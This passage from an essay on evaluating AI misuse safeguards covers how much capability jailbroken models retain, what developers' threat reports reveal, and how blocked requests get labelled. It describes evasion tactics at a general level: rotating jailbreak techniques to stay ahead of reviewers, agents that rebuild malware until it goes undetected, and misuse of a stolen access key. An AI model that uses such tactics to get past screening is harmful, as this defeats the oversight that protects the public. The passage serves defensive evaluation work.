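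Judging capability gain also requires checking the reply. Anthropic reported in 2025 that jailbroken answers usually contained less detail than those of an unguarded model. On seven of eight chemical-weapons questions, the average successful jailbreak scored about 60% to 75% as high as the unguarded model. Part of the gap arose because red-teamers moved on as soon as an answer passed.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and disputes the general idea that jailbreaks weaken a model. Developers therefore shouldn't lower a jailbreak's grade because they assume its answers will be poor.

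### What published cases can show

Developers sometimes publish reports of misuse they have found. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

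These cases can show what kinds of misuse occur, but not how common each kind is or what share of it Anthropic catches. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company also finds cases through intelligence partners and public sources, so the cases don't show what screening alone would find. Apart from one distillation case, none involved Fable or Mythos models. That is weak evidence of those models' safety, since Fable 5 came out only in June and the report could include only detected misuse.

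The cases are more useful for testing a screen's assumptions. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Attackers who did the same with jailbreaks could replace a technique after a few uses, and reviewers might never read enough examples to recognise it.

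In another case, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer that relied on the account's history would have seen the victim's record. Sudden changes in an account's behaviour may therefore deserve attention even when its history is good.

Some cases remain ambiguous even after investigation. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread and evade immunity. Anthropic said such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments or make the virus more dangerous.

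A reviewer on the example service would record the request as a false positive, because the model did not help. That label would be correct for counting successful jailbreaks, but as training data it would teach the classifier that such requests are harmless. Developers should therefore separately record whether a request was dangerous, whether the user tried a jailbreak, and whether the model helped.
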